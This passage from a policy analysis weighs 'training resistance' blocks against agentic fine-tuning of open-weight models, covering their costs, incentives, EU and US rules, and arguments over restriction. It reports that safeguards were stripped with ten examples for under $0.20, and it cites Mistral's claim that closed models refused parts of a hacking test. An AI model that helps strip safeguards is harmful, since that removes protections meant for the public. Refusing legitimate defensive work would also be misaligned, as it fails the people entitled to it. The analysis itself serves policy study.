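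For a model of ordinary quality, a is close to 1 today. Developers published Kimi K3, Large 4 and Ergo within about four months of each other, and all three already work as agents. For a predictor much better than any of these, a would be lower at first, but perhaps not for long. Tunguz, a venture investor, argues that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over gpt-oss because Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old and gpt-oss was eight months old, and calls eight months three generations of models. That is only one reading of one decision, but Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If a rival open model caught up within a year, the block would prevent at most a year's worth of harm.

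### Who pays and who benefits

A developer that weighed only its own interests would adopt a block less often than it should under this test. In the most favourable row of the table, the block prevents 27 units of harm and costs 10. Most of that harm would have fallen on strangers. If the developer would have borne 5% of it, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and bears half the cost of the block, it gains 1.35 units and loses 5. It will decline, although adopting the block would have left everyone together 17 units better off. Pollution poses the same problem, which governments usually address through regulation or liability.

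The test assumes that customers lose half their value whatever else is available, but when a is 0.9 most of them can switch to another model. If they then lose only 5% of their value, their total loss falls to 1 unit, which is less than the benefit of 3, so the block passes the test. But the developer loses the customers who switch. Plentiful substitutes therefore reduce the harm to customers but increase the loss to the company that would have to install the block, which gives it little reason to do so voluntarily.

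### Could rules change the answer?

A rule that applied to every developer would solve both problems, because no developer would lose customers to an unblocked rival, and *a* would fall. The rules and proposals below were designed for other purposes, and most would not have this effect.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties unless they pose systemic risk. Mistral's documents do not make clear how the company classifies Large 4, according to news.at.

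By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 32 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning such a model once on the 78 records that improved GLM-4.5, about 3.3 million tokens, would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, or a ten-millionth of the threshold. Rules based on computing can therefore identify the companies that make large models, but would almost certainly miss a person who turns one into an agent.

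Gomes makes the same complaint about safety training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, yet researchers had already removed safeguards with ten examples and less than $0.20 of training. Cursor, which used more computing on Composer 2 than Moonshot had used on the base model, would presumably count as a provider. A shop that trains a model to handle refunds would not, nor would most people who modify a model to do harm. A duty to prevent unwanted agentic training would therefore have to fall on the original developer and apply before release.

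None of the EU rules that Gomes describes requires training resistance, and it is unclear whether any other rule does. The most likely place to find such a requirement is the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Government purchasing terms and Chinese regulations would also need to be checked before anyone could say that none exists.

In the United States, the debate in late 2026 is about where models come from. Amazon's Peter DeSantis says customers worry about rules that would block Chinese models or force companies to disclose their use, ABC Money reports. The House chairs whose investigation was described earlier want Chinese models out of federal work. Interconnected discusses two tools the government could use. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and the government can put a company on a sanctions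 list. Peter Harrell, a former official, doubts that courts would let the government ban plain downloading, because the law may treat a download as exempt information. Moonshot's new licence makes intervention easier, since a cloud company that signs an agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it.

Restrictions like these would not lower a for the people who matter most. An American company would stop using Kimi, but a criminal would keep the copy already on disk or download one from a foreign site. The company would then have fewer alternatives to a blocked American model, so l would rise. If l rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cost of the block in the example would rise from 10 to 14 with no added benefit.

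China could have a greater effect if its draft export restrictions ended the release of its best open models. But Mistral and Amazon would also have to stop releasing such models or add blocks to them, and both have just published large models that customers may train. If governments persuaded every leading developer to keep its weights private, a block would have no new open models to protect.

Procurement and liability rules would put financial pressure on developers. A government could refuse to buy models that lack training resistance, which might create a market for resistant models, but it would not remove the non-resistant ones from the internet. Government buyers also tend to want models they can train further. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* presents Mistral as an option for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, and much of the appeal is being able to adapt the model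 locally.

Liability could correct the mismatch between the developer's costs and everyone else's if courts held developers responsible for what others predictably train their models to do. Current law seems to place that responsibility on others. Gomes reads the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as making whoever deploys a modified model responsible for it. This gives a shop a reason to test its refund agent, but it gives the original developer little reason to add a block and does nothing about criminals nobody can find or sue.

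Any rule that required training resistance would also need a way to check compliance. Casper and colleagues report that no standard test exists, that results depend heavily on training settings, and that poor tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had applied a particular safety method, but doing so for a large model takes far too much computation. A regulator would itself have to attack each model before release, using several kinds of data and training both by example and by reward.

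### The case against restriction

Gomes argues that restricting open models leaves the underlying weakness in place, because someone can also fine-tune away a closed model's safeguards if the provider sells fine-tuning. Gomes adds that restriction pushes people towards unsupervised channels, citing a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show that people evade bans on things they want, but neither involved model weights, so they are weaker evidence for any forecast about training resistance.

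The other half of the argument is about power. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power. Most governments and companies elsewhere cannot train a large model from scratch, but they can download one and adapt it to their own language, laws and institutions. A defence like SpecDef, which makes all fine-tuning harder, would take away that option and leave the original developer with the only trainable copy.

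Training resistance avoids part of Gomes's objection. People could still download and run the model, and the defence would act on fine-tuning, where Gomes sees the real weakness. A block that affected only agentic training would leave a ministry free to teach the model its language. But it would stop the ministry from building its own agents, which may be what it wants most in a few years.

Gomes would rather put safeguards in the hardware, with chips that record training runs and limit the computing available to unverified runs. This could help against large projects, but the limit would have to be extraordinarily low to constrain agentic fine-tuning. The 10¹⁸ operations in the earlier example would take a single modern AI chip less than an hour, although a model as big as Large 4 needs several chips to fit in memory.

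Developers make a similar case. Mistral says Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in a hacking test on which leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, so a model that refuses to help hinders them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also dismissed American AI executives' warnings about existential risk as self-serving. He has a commercial interest too, since Mistral sells the kind of AI those executives warn about.

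### The case for accepting the cost

Those who favour strong safeguards stress that nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues point out that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues nevertheless want both open and closed models to exist. They warn that closed release can concentrate power, and argue that several imperfect safeguards together can still reduce harm considerably.

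A cautious publisher has a good argument for releasing a blocked model first, because it can publish an unblocked version later but can't take one back. In the invented example, if the 10 units of cost build up evenly over two years, a six-month block costs 2.5 units. During those months the publisher could watch what people try to do with the model and pay outside experts to attack it. The argument is strongest when a is low. If an equivalent unblocked model is already available, the publisher learns something from waiting but prevents almost nothing.

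The cost argument is less secure than it sounds because it assumes that the defence works. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence delays an attacker by only an afternoon, *d* is close to zero and no value of *a* can justify the defence.

### Where adoption is most plausible

A publicly funded or nonprofit predictor like the Scientist AI is the best candidate. Its publisher would want the model to stay non-agentic and would have few customers who want to train agents. If those customers accounted for 2% of the model's value instead of 20%, the cost in the example would fall from 10 to 1, and the block would be worthwhile even at a = 0.9. The publisher could also keep an unlocked copy for approved projects, which LawZero might want for its own research on agentic extensions. The main doubt is whether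 such a publisher would release weights at all, since keeping them private would protect the model better.

Specialized scientific models come next. A model that predicts how proteins behave, for example, might be far ahead of any open alternative. Most of its users would want predictions, so its publisher could block agentic training without upsetting many of them. Laboratories that automate their experiments would object, however.

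A lock could appeal to a commercial developer that wanted to sell fine-tuning as well as hosting, for the reasons given earlier. It would be easier to justify as protection for the developer's investment than as a safety measure, and customers might accept it on a small free version of a larger paid model.

A block would be most useful if all leading developers agreed to it, but such agreement is the hardest to obtain. At least the United States, China and the European Union would need to impose similar duties, and American and Chinese policy is now mainly about keeping each country's models from the other. A serious incident involving an agent built from an open model might change that. Governments would then probably consider first whether to ban the release of such models' weights, and a tested defence would give them a less drastic option.
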